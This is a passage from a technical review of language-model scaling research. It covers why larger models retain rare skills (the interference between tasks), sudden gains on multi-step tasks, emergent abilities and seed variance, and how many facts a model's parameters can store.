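| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 0.082 | 1.4 trillion |
| 35 billion | 0.104 | 3.6 trillion |
| 20 billion | 0.126 | 16 trillion |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | No amount is enough |

According to the formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss with 2.6 times the data. Matching it becomes impossible only below about 11 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, a news report on the paper, goes further than the formula supports when it claims that a small model never reaches the loss of a large one, however much data it gets.

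Huang and colleagues also attribute the wrong loss exponents to Chinchilla. They give 0.46 and 0.51, but the exponents in the original fit are 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues use 0.46 and 0.51 to describe how fast the best model size and the best amount of data grow with compute. Those two numbers also come from different methods. One gave 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data, and the other gave 0.49 and 0.51. Growth exponents are easy to confuse with loss exponents because researchers can calculate the former from the latter, as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) explains. The conclusion still holds with the correct exponents. Under the standard formula, the excess loss of a compute-optimal model and that of a model with unlimited data both fall as N^(−a), so the large model's advantage has to come from a large enough ratio of sizes.

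It is unclear how far to trust that ratio, because nobody has trained a model on unlimited data and the size term is therefore an extrapolation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found, reassuringly, that the fitted constants barely change with the method of counting parameters. But Mlodozeniec and Frei show how far such extrapolations can diverge. They also found that standard fits to four sets of training runs missed the best achievable fit by 2% to 180%.

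The argument also concerns only average loss, so it doesn't show whether the large model's advantage comes from a few tasks that the small model fails or from slight improvements on every sentence. To find out, Huang and colleagues built a network whose tasks they had designed.

### Which features a narrow network keeps

The network receives 1,024 random numbers and a label that identifies one of 32 tasks (16 in some runs). Each task's correct output depends on its own set of directions in the input, called the task's features. The network compresses the input into N numbers, shared by all the tasks, before it produces an output. Because the network is entirely linear, it can keep at most N features across all tasks.

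Each feature has a strength, s, which is how much the squared error on its task falls if the network keeps it. If the task makes up a share p of the training examples, keeping the feature lowers the average error by

u = p × s

Huang and colleagues call u the feature's utility. A network of width N achieves the lowest average error by keeping the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

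Suppose two tasks each have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The table ranks their features by utility when the rare task makes up 5% of the examples and when it makes up 12%.

| Width needed | Feature, rare task at 5% | Utility | Feature, rare task at 12% | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, 1st | 0.950 | Common task, 1st | 0.880 |
| 2 | Common task, 2nd | 0.238 | Common task, 2nd | 0.220 |
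| 3 | Common task, 3rd | 0.106 | **Rare task, 1st** | 0.120 |
| 4 | Common task, 4th | 0.059 | Common task, 3rd | 0.098 |
| 5 | **Rare task, 1st** | 0.050 | Common task, 4th | 0.055 |

When the rare task makes up 5% of the examples, the network needs a width of 5 to learn the task's first feature. At 12%, it needs a width of 3. At 0.25%, it would need a width of 20, because 19 features of the common task would rank above the rare task's first. With these feature strengths, the width needed grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of the common task's frequency to the rare task's.

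A network of width 4 could learn something about the 5% task by keeping that task's first feature instead of the common task's fourth. But its average error would rise by 0.009, so training favours the common task. More data wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change which features reduce the average error most. In the quantization model, a common skill takes up a fixed amount of room and leaves the rest free, whereas here the common task keeps using more width for ever finer details.

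When each of 32 tasks had a single feature, the kth most common task appeared at width k, as the rule predicted, to the precision that the 17 tested widths allowed. Training for a million steps, ten times the usual length, did not help the network learn the tasks it had missed. Huang and colleagues also varied complexity, the number of features needed to cover 90% of a task, between 2 and 12. Utility still predicted the order in which the network acquired features, but frequency alone no longer did.

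A theorem already gives the best solution for a linear network of this kind, so the agreement mainly confirms that ordinary training finds it. A language model, however, can use superposition to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, with some overlap between them, so one should not expect a sharp cut-off after the Nth feature.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes the result of training. Huang and colleagues also studied how training reaches that result, starting with a single neuron that has to serve two tasks. Each task has its own best direction for the neuron, and the two directions are at right angles. If θ is the angle between the neuron's direction and the common task's best direction, the error is sin²θ on the common task and cos²θ on the rare task.

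A rare example turns the neuron slightly towards the rare task. Each common example that follows turns it back, multiplying θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. After a gap of G common examples, what remains of the original angle θ0 is

θ0 × e^(−2ηG)

With a learning rate of 0.01, about 37% of the rare task's progress is left after 50 common examples and less than 2% after 200. If the next rare example comes later than that, the neuron must be trained on the task again almost from the beginning.

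Adding a second neuron changes the outcome. In a simulation where 90% of the examples came from the common task, each neuron specialised in a different task, and the neuron on the rare task stayed close to its ideal direction.

In a network with many neurons, the same effect depends on how much error remains on the common tasks. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient from those tasks is at most 2√(u₁δ), where u₁ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features and δ is the remaining error on those tasks, weighted by frequency. If a wider network cuts δ to a hundredth of its value, this bound falls to a tenth. The common tasks then produce only weak updates, which leave new features for the rare task largely intact.

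This is only an upper limit, so a large remaining error doesn't guarantee a large gradient. A narrow network that has reached the best compromise for its common tasks also has a gradient of zero, but it responds differently to a rare example. The rare feature has to displace a valuable common one, and the next common examples undo the change, whereas in a wide network the rare feature displaces something of little value or nothing at all.

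### Changing the gap between rare examples

The capacity and interference explanations both predict that narrow networks will fail at rare tasks, so an experiment is needed to tell them apart. Huang and colleagues changed the rare task's timing but not its overall frequency. They withheld the task for a set number of steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch. The rarest task made up about 0.06% of the examples, so with batches of 512 and a gap of 1,280 steps, nearly 400 of its examples arrived at once.

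Longer gaps between injections left less of the rare task in the network at the end of training at every width, so overall frequency was not the only factor. The decline was much steeper in narrow networks because they kept less of what they learned between injections. Measurements showed that a narrow network represented the rare task a little better after each injection, then fell back almost to zero before the next one, while a wide network kept enough of the gain to build on. Networks of intermediate width learned the task when the gaps were short but failed when they were long, which capacity alone cannot explain.

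Part of the penalty for long gaps may have a cause other than forgetting. The researchers used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates, and they capped the size of the gradient. A network may therefore learn less from one step on 400 rare examples than from many steps on a few examples each, even if it forgets nothing. But that would not explain why the narrow networks got worse at the rare task between injections.

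Huang and colleagues conclude from this that memorising rare examples is a step towards generalising from them. On their account, a handful of examples can't reveal a general rule, so at first a network can only store traces of those examples. If it keeps the traces long enough, they can combine to form the rule.

### Two invented tasks in OLMo

To test whether language models behave the same way, the researchers trained OLMo models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, at five nominal sizes: 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used Dolma, the text collection on which earlier OLMo models were trained. The longest runs covered 210 billion tokens in about 50,000 batches. Width grew from 64 in the smallest model to 4,096 in the largest. Every model had 16 layers except the smallest, which had 8.

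It's hard to count how often ordinary text requires a skill, because the same skill can appear in many forms. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding two invented tasks to the text. They assigned each of 100 random vocabulary tokens a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of these tokens and has to predict a third that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, it has to predict the token for the sum, starting again from 0 after 99, so 70 and 50 give 20. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs in each task went into the training text, and the other half tested whether the model had learned the rule or just memorized pairs.

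The frequencies ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. In the long runs, one example per batch means one per 4.2 million tokens. At that frequency, each of the 5,000 training pairs appears about ten times over 50,000 batches, compared with about once at the lowest frequency.

Larger models learned the rare versions of the tasks much better, on both the test pairs and the training pairs. On modular addition, only larger models with frequent examples showed grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and much later starts to get new ones right. In a repeat of the timing experiment, the models saw N examples every N batches, for values of N from 1 to 100. Small gaps made almost no difference, but larger gaps raised the loss on the task even though the total number of examples was the same.

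Each model's loss on the comparison task can also be plotted against its loss on ordinary web text at the same point in training. With 10 to 100 examples of the task per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve. Larger models moved along it faster, but a small and a large model with the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the task. With one example per batch, the smaller models diverged from the shared curve one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off at different values. Loss on ordinary text was therefore not enough to predict performance on the rare version of the task, because larger models did better at the same loss.

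### Features and gradients inside the models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the rule itself in the models' internal vectors. For the comparison task, they found a single direction in the residual stream after the first layer that encodes a token's place in the secret order. To test this, they replaced a token's value along that direction with the value from another example, and the model's answer changed to match in 96% of cases. For modular addition, they looked for Fourier modes, which are periodic patterns that let a model represent numbers as positions around a circle. A circle suits this task because the addition starts again after 99.

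Both kinds of feature appeared faster in larger models and when the task was more frequent, and models that had them also scored well on the test pairs. The intervention shows that a model trained successfully on the comparison task uses the corresponding feature. The evidence across model sizes is only correlational, because the researchers did not add the missing feature to a small model or prevent a large one from forming it.

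They also measured interference directly, using runs with 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. In each model, they selected the neurons in the first feed-forward layer that had the largest gradients on the task. They used the gradient over all 10,000 pairs as a reference direction for learning the task. They then compared other gradients with it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

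| Model | Whole batch, when it contains the task | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Fluctuates widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Close to zero |
| 1 billion | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, batches with the task moved these neurons slightly towards learning it, and ordinary text hardly affected that direction. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text constantly disturbed the same direction. Width alone explains some of this difference, because random directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions. The models' widths are 192 and 2,048, so chance overlaps should shrink by a factor of about 3.3, and the spread in the last column shrank by a factor of 4.5. This fits the theory that extra width reduces interference between tasks.

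The table shows that ordinary text and the rare task affect the same parameters in the small model, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary text erases the task. Erasure would give negative similarities, but the small model's average similarity is positive, so on average the updates from ordinary text pointed slightly towards the task. The loss on the task after each injection is better evidence for forgetting, because it showed that larger models retained more of what they had just learned.

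### Other explanations for the advantage of size

The width-4 network shows that a model can fail at a task even when some setting of its parameters would solve it. The comparison task in OLMo also suggests that the small models' failures were not due to a lack of expressive power, since they followed the same curve as the large models when examples were frequent. It remains unclear why the smaller models failed at modular addition. They did not grok it even at the highest frequency, and perhaps they could not represent the solution at all.

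Another possible explanation is that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. If so, a small model would catch up with longer training. But in the longest runs, the OLMo model with 20 million parameters saw more than 7,000 tokens per parameter, and the small models' loss on the rare task had levelled off. This evidence is not conclusive, because the learning rate fell throughout training, which flattens any loss curve. All five model sizes also started from the same learning rate, 0.0003. Hoffmann and colleagues gave their smallest models a higher peak rate than their largest, so the small OLMo models might have done better with a rate chosen for their size.

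Work on verbatim memorisation suggests that the main effect of size is to let a model memorise rarer sequences. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) counted how many times models had to see a sequence before they memorised it. Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations, probably because models learn them later in training, when they have become better at memorising. In 12-layer models, the number was proportional to the sequence's frequency rank to the power −0.7, so a sequence ten times further down the frequency ranking needed only a fifth as many presentations. The exponent was the same at every model size, but the pattern extended to rarer sequences in larger models. This fits the idea that small models run out of room or forget too quickly, though memorising a sequence is simpler than learning a rule.

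A study of fine-tuning shows that size doesn't always remove interference. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) trained two of Meta's Llama models on the same questions in differently worded templates. The gradients from different templates interfered with each other about as much in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the smaller one, and more in the early layers of both models than in the later ones. But the 8-billion-parameter model was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and adjusts a small added set. This gave it far less capacity to learn the new task than its total size suggests, so the result is only weak evidence about interference in pretraining.

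Huang and colleagues present interference as an addition to the other explanations. In their view, expressive power limits what a model can represent, sample efficiency affects how well it uses its data, and interference affects what it retains. They acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. In language models, they tested only two artificial tasks over a limited range of frequencies, and no model had more than 4 billion parameters. They varied task complexity only in the small linear network, because nobody has a good way to measure the complexity of a natural task. The largest models of 2026 are far bigger and may forget too little for this mechanism to matter much, except on tasks much rarer than the ones tested here.

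### When more examples can replace a larger model

A feature's utility is its frequency times its strength, so a developer who wants a particular skill can raise that skill's share of the training data instead of widening the model. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient, and The Decoder presents it as the paper's main practical lesson. In the two-task example, raising the rare task from 5% to 12% of the examples has the same effect on its first feature as increasing the network's width from 3 to 5.

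In OLMo, adding examples of the comparison task appears to take far less compute than enlarging the model. Going from one example per batch to ten would bring the task into the range where small models follow the same curve as large ones. Each example is four tokens long, so the extra examples would make up less than 0.001% of the training text. Moving from the 300-million-parameter model to the 1-billion-parameter one takes more than three times the compute. However, few natural skills fit into four tokens, and useful examples of a real skill are much harder to write.

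When the network is full, the exchange also worsens performance on other tasks. At a width of 3, the change from 5% to 12% gives the rare task its first feature, but the common task loses its third. If the strengths continue in the same pattern, the rare task's error falls from 1.64 to 0.64, while the common task's error rises from 0.28 to 0.39. A larger network could keep both features. Experiments with whole training mixtures have measured such declines in performance on ordinary text.

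More examples can therefore substitute for a larger model when the developer knows which skill is missing, can produce varied examples of it, and has a model that can represent the solution. A small model also learns more from the same examples when they arrive regularly than when they come in widely separated clumps. Adding examples works less well for a long list of rare skills, because raising one skill's share of the training text lowers the share left for others, and developers can't add examples of a skill they haven't thought of. A larger model can learn more of these skills from the same text without anyone listing them first.

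## Tasks that combine several skills, and sudden gains

Each invented task in the OLMo experiments depends on a single rule. Many useful tasks, such as long arithmetic or writing a working program, need a series of correct steps, and one mistake usually ruins the result. If models get gradually better at each step as they get larger, their score on the whole task can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply.

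### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes on different steps are independent. The model then completes the task with probability p^k. For ten steps this gives:

| Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right, out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right | Total loss on the ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 2.8% | 3.57 |
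| 0.80 | 8.0 | 10.7% | 2.23 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 34.9% | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% | 0.51 |

(The last column treats each step as one token, so the total loss is −10 ln p.) Raising p from 0.70 to 0.95 makes each step about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the whole task 21 times as likely. Raising p by one more percentage point adds about 0.4 points to the whole-task score when p is 0.70, and more than six points when p is 0.95.

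In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa and colleagues proposed this multiplicative account as a partial explanation of sudden abilities. They trained diffusion models, which generate images, on a synthetic task of combining visual concepts, and did not test language models. Progress on each concept multiplied the effect of progress on the others, so the models suddenly became able to produce combinations absent from the training data.

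Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) seems to suggest the opposite. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theory as saying that competence at combinations of skills improves at the same rate as competence at single skills. The two accounts are compatible once single steps are reliable. A model that fails 1% of single steps fails about 9.6% of ten-step tasks, and halving the single-step failure rate to 0.5% roughly halves the ten-step rate, to 4.9%. The steep rise in success on ten-step tasks happens earlier, when most attempts still fail.

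The formula depends heavily on the steps being independent. A model with p = 0.7 might get every step right on 70% of the tasks and every step wrong on the rest. It would then complete 70% of the tasks instead of 2.8%, and its score on whole tasks would rise no faster than its score on individual steps. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will also do better than p^k.

A model can do worse on a combined task than expected from its skill at each step, if combining the steps is a separate skill. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that had learned two kinds of algebra problem and then practised chains of three to five of them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model learned to solve these chains if its earlier training included some two-part chains. Without those examples, it did not improve with practice, although it could already solve the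 individual problems.

### Scores that create a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones do not, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across several sciences. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of score. They argued that a score that changes abruptly or non-linearly with the model's output can make smooth progress look sudden, and that a continuous score computed from the same outputs removes the jump.

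The table above also illustrates this argument. The scores in the third column, from a test that accepts only a fully correct ten-token answer, jump suddenly. The second column shows partial credit and the fourth shows loss, and neither has a jump. The two accounts therefore use the same arithmetic. The jump still matters to someone who needs a program that runs, but it doesn't imply a sudden change inside the model.

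Rescoring the same outputs is the first way to tell the explanations apart. If partial credit or the loss on the answer tokens improves smoothly, all-or-nothing scoring is enough to explain the jump. If the loss on those tokens also drops abruptly, the scoring rule cannot be the cause. Testing the multiplicative account also requires measuring each step separately. If this account is right, the steps' success rates should multiply to give the score on the whole task, and longer versions of the task should improve later and more steeply.

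Researchers have found both smooth and abrupt cases. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that some jumps become smooth when measured with continuous scores, but others remain. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes it as contested whether abilities emerge suddenly.

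### Quiet features

Some of the clearest abrupt drops in loss come from tasks with known algorithms. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, at most 512 wide, on ten such tasks, including binary addition and several graph problems. They computed the loss only on the answer. No model saw an example twice, so the drops were not grokking.

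On six of the ten tasks, the best loss for a given amount of compute stayed flat or fell slowly, then dropped steeply. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the drop, because loss is continuous. Binary addition suggests that the drop comes late because partial knowledge hardly lowers the loss. Each bit of the sum is the parity of two input bits and a carry, so knowing only some of them helps little, as in the sparse parity task. Another task, finding the run of adjacent numbers in a list with the largest sum, showed a plateau for longer lists but not for lists of eight numbers, as one would expect if longer lists required a model to combine more pieces before its loss could fall much.

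The researchers looked for those pieces by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular quantity from the model's internal vectors. For 16-bit addition, the probes could predict some of the carries well before the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues call such features quiet, because the model represents them without yet doing noticeably better at the task.

They then tested whether successful models used the features. For each feature, they shifted the internal vector just far enough that the probe could no longer tell the feature's two possible values apart, then compared the damage with the damage from removing a random direction.

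| Task | Removed feature | Normal loss | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | Below 0.000001 | 0.031 | Below 0.000001 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | Below 0.000001 | 0.789 | 0.00004 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Points waiting for a visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |
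| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Not every feature mattered. Removing the next bit of the first number had no effect on 16-bit addition, although it ruined 32-bit addition.

The ablations show that trained models rely on most of these features, but they don't show that the early, quiet versions caused the later drop in loss. Two observations cast some doubt on that. In the runs with the most compute, many quiet features became harder to read again after the drop, perhaps because the models had switched to another representation. Some features also appeared at the same time, even though the textbook algorithm needs one to compute the other.

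### Breakthroughs hidden in the mean loss

A probe can find only a feature that a researcher has thought of. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden gains without specifying the skills first. Their method, POLCA, starts from the change in loss on one token between two saved versions of a model. It splits that change among different directions of movement in the model's parameters. The share that belongs to direction b is approximately

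(b · g) × (b · m)

where g is the gradient of the loss on that token and m is the movement of all the parameters between the two versions. A further term corrects for curvature. The method uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, then groups tokens whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction.

Unlike the per-token loss curves for Pythia, POLCA can separate the gains on a token that depends on several skills, if different skills correspond to different directions.

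The team first tested POLCA on a three-layer model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions of the answer but not the cases that needed a carry, which made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, one group was 97% carries. About 36% of the POLCA groups, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss, showed a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the mean loss had already levelled off.

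The 97% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it is the best result across all the groups, and POLCA makes a separate set of groups for each direction. But POLCA also found a group that was 90% carries along one of the two leading directions, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

In a test on English Wikipedia with a 40-million-parameter model, 22 of the 26 directions examined had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose these labels afterwards and partly by hand, so they are weaker evidence than the carries. The method also requires many saved versions of a model and curvature calculations that need a lot of computing power, and nobody has shown that it works on a large model.

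The overall loss curve may depend little on how sudden each gain is. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), models trained on synthetic problems learned easier levels before harder ones, and the mean loss depended mostly on when each level improved and much less on the shape of each drop in loss.

### The implicit curriculum

If complex skills depend on simpler ones, different models should learn them in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (not the team behind the Domino model) call this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", and the matching composite task to turn it into "RUNNING".

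The study tested saved versions of ten open models: four OLMo models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion, and the 7-billion-parameter models Amber and Crystal. Most of the saved versions came from the first trillion tokens of training. A task counted as learned when accuracy first exceeded 80%.

Every model learned early to copy and to answer simple questions about what a pronoun refers to. Changing letter case came next, then word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder and composite tasks. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which they learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. The orders were similar even though the models differ in training data as well as size. Amber learned mostly from natural language and Crystal from a mixture with much more code,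 yet their orders correlated at 0.87.

The agreement depends on the definition of learning. When a task counted as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50. The researchers argue that a fixed threshold is more meaningful, because a weak model can reach most of its own best score and still be unable to do the task. Their argument is reasonable, but using a fixed threshold limits the claim to the order in which models become able to do the tasks.

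Models learned the composite task no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 comparisons (71%). They learned it before one part in 19 comparisons and before both in three. If the order were random, a composite would come after both parts only about a third of the time, so 71% is well above chance. But ties count as support for the hypothesis that parts come first, and so may composites that a model never learned. The three comparisons where the composite came before both parts all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences and the composites used single words, so the simple task may have been harder than the step it was meant to represent.

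Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, using the accuracy curves of similar tasks. To measure similarity, they averaged the model's internal vectors for each task over prompts the model had answered correctly, then compared these averages. The average squared correlation between predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. Squared correlation ignores errors in the height of a curve, so the average error in accuracy, which ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points, is more informative.

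Most of the useful information came from other composite tasks. When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose from about 11 to 24 points, which suggests that composite tasks share something beyond their parts. The method does not forecast new abilities, because it needs correct answers to a task to compute the task's vector, so the model must already be able to do the task at least some of the time.

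### Why uneven data can help

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Power Law*, found that models learned combinations of skills better from an uneven mixture of skills than from an even one, even though small models have trouble retaining rare skills. They trained models on multi-step arithmetic and on state tracking, which requires applying a series of rearrangements in order. One group trained on data in which every skill was equally common, and the other on data in which the frequency of skill i was proportional to i^(−1.5). They then tested both groups on data in which all skills were equally common.

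The models trained on uneven data learned arithmetic faster and learned a state-tracking task that the others did not learn. The team also proved that power-law data reduces the number of examples needed for a simplified task.

A likely reason is that uneven data contains more examples with only a few distinct skills. Suppose each example combines four skills from a set of 100. With the power-law frequencies, about one example in six uses only the three most common skills. With equal frequencies, fewer than one in a million uses only a given three. A model can learn the common skills from the simpler examples, and then a rare skill may be the only one in an example that it hasn't learned. Simpler examples made the same difference in Michaud and colleagues' 16-bit parity task. These results come from artificial tasks and don't show that the particular unevenness of ordinary text is best.

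Larger models do not necessarily need less data to learn tasks that combine several skills. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) measured how many examples models needed to learn tasks that chain two or three lookups. Doubling the number of symbols multiplied the number of examples needed by 4.4 to 4.9 in the two-step task and by 5.7 to 6.1 in the three-step task. The growth rates were similar for models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

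### The same training with different random seeds

These comparisons are harder to interpret if two models with the same size and data can end up with different abilities. Two such models can still differ in their random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and often the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers with different seeds at each of several sizes. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

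At many sizes the scores were bimodal, with one low cluster and one high cluster. As models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average over all seeds rose more gradually. The proportion of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs also mostly rose gradually.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump could fall between any two neighboring sizes, although nothing special happens there. There is also a 39% chance that one model will succeed and a larger one will fail.

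The addition experiment still had a real threshold. No model succeeded at the smallest sizes, and successful runs suddenly appeared when the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. But the models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded, so a single series of runs would probably have overestimated the minimum size.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They therefore disagree that the measurement account is a complete explanation. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still showed abrupt gains under continuous scores.

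Repeating the full training of a large model 80 times would cost too much, so the team instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, the smaller model's runs split into two clusters. One scored near zero because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All runs of the larger model scored around 25% or higher.

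The loss on the questions was also bimodal, but the two groups of models differ mainly in whether they learned the format, so the split is little evidence about their knowledge of the subjects. Resetting two parts of a trained model is also a much smaller change than training a new one from scratch. The evidence that large models vary in this way is therefore weak, though few developers could afford to check.

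The pattern was different in a smaller experiment, which trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Adding layers made the models more consistent, but not always correct. Most three-layer models scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

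### Finding the steps in advance

To forecast a sudden gain on a task from the task's steps, a researcher would have to list those steps before any model could do the task, measure how well smaller models do each one, and know how the steps combine. Nobody has a reliable way to make that list. Naidu and colleagues knew the algorithms in advance, and Liu and colleagues chose the parts of their composite tasks, though models still learned some of them in the wrong order. POLCA and the gradient clusters of Michaud and colleagues can suggest skills that nobody specified, but only after a model has begun to learn them.

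An incomplete list of steps can make a forecast badly wrong. If a model gets each of ten listed steps right 95% of the time, the formula predicts success on 60% of tasks. One overlooked step that succeeds only 10% of the time would reduce the actual figure to 6%. Once larger models improved at that step, the score on the whole task would jump, even if accuracy on the ten listed steps stayed the same.

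## How parameters store facts, and which ones do

Researchers can study isolated facts without listing a task's steps. A model can name the number 346 by following a rule, but no rule gives the year a particular bridge opened, so the model has to store that year in its parameters. Researchers can also count facts and compare the number a model stores with its size.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

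The usual account places facts in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron in such a layer has two lists of parameters, both as long as the running vector. The first list, called the key, determines which inputs activate the neuron. The second, called the value, is what an active neuron adds to the running vector. For an input vector x, the layer's output is

f(k₁ · x) v₁ + f(k₂ · x) v₂ + ...

with one term per neuron. The product k · x measures how well the input matches the key, and f is the layer's nonlinear function. Suppose that the vector at the end of "The capital of France is" matches one neuron's key, and that the neuron's value raises the probability of "Paris". The neuron then works like an entry in a lookup table. Attention heads do part of the work, because they bring the information about France to the position where the model predicts the next word.

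Geva and colleagues proposed this reading in 2021. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites two further results from 2022. Dai and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons" responsible for particular facts, and Meng and colleagues located facts inside a model and edited them. Meng's edits show that the changed parameters influence the answer, but other parameters could still hold part of the fact.

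A lookup table with one fact per neuron would also be far too small. A 1-billion-parameter model with 16 layers, a width of 2,048 and the usual fourfold expansion has about 131,000 feed-forward neurons. Capacity measurements suggest that a model this size can store more than 200 million simple facts. Each neuron must therefore help store many facts, which is a case of superposition.

### Counting bits per parameter

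To measure capacity, researchers express facts in bits. If a fact has n equally likely answers, storing the right one takes log₂ n bits. A founding year somewhere between 1500 and 2025, for example, takes about 9 bits. If a model has learned N such facts, its capacity in bits per parameter is

N × log₂ n / (number of parameters)

Most experiments use invented facts with random answers because a model could partly guess real ones, for example by inferring from a university's name that it is probably old.

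Allen-Zhu and Li (Yuanzhi Li, not the author of the probes) trained models of the GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral designs on invented biographies. They measured about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random sequences and arrived at about 3.6 bits. For a model with 1 billion parameters, these estimates imply the following capacities:

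| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Founding years, at 9 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 1 | 125 megabytes | 111 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 250 megabytes | 222 million |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 megabytes | 400 million |

At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 2 gigabytes. The facts take up 2 bits per parameter, or an eighth of the total.

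A real model would store fewer facts than the table shows, because it also needs parameters for grammar and other abilities. Its training data may also repeat each fact too few times for the model to store it. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 billion tokens for a model of this size. If stating a fact took ten tokens and the text contained nothing else, each of the 222 million facts would appear only nine times, which would limit how many the model stored long before its parameter count did.

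### Whether capacity grows in proportion to size

If a model stores a fixed number of bits per parameter, doubling its parameters doubles the number of facts it can store. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) disputes this linear relation. It argues that earlier experiments found it because the researchers tuned their models too little and trained them too briefly. For instance, Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about 1 trillion parameters. They trained their models for 50 to 200 passes through the data, although their own analysis showed that recall kept improving up to about 1,000 passes.

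The facts in the new study are random triples of the form "Paris, capital of, France". The model receives the subject and relation and must predict the object. For each number of facts, the team looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could get every fact right. They tried 60 combinations of training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules. They also put every fact in every batch and allowed up to 40,000 training steps, so a model could see each fact 40 times as often as in the longer runs by Allen-Zhu and Li.

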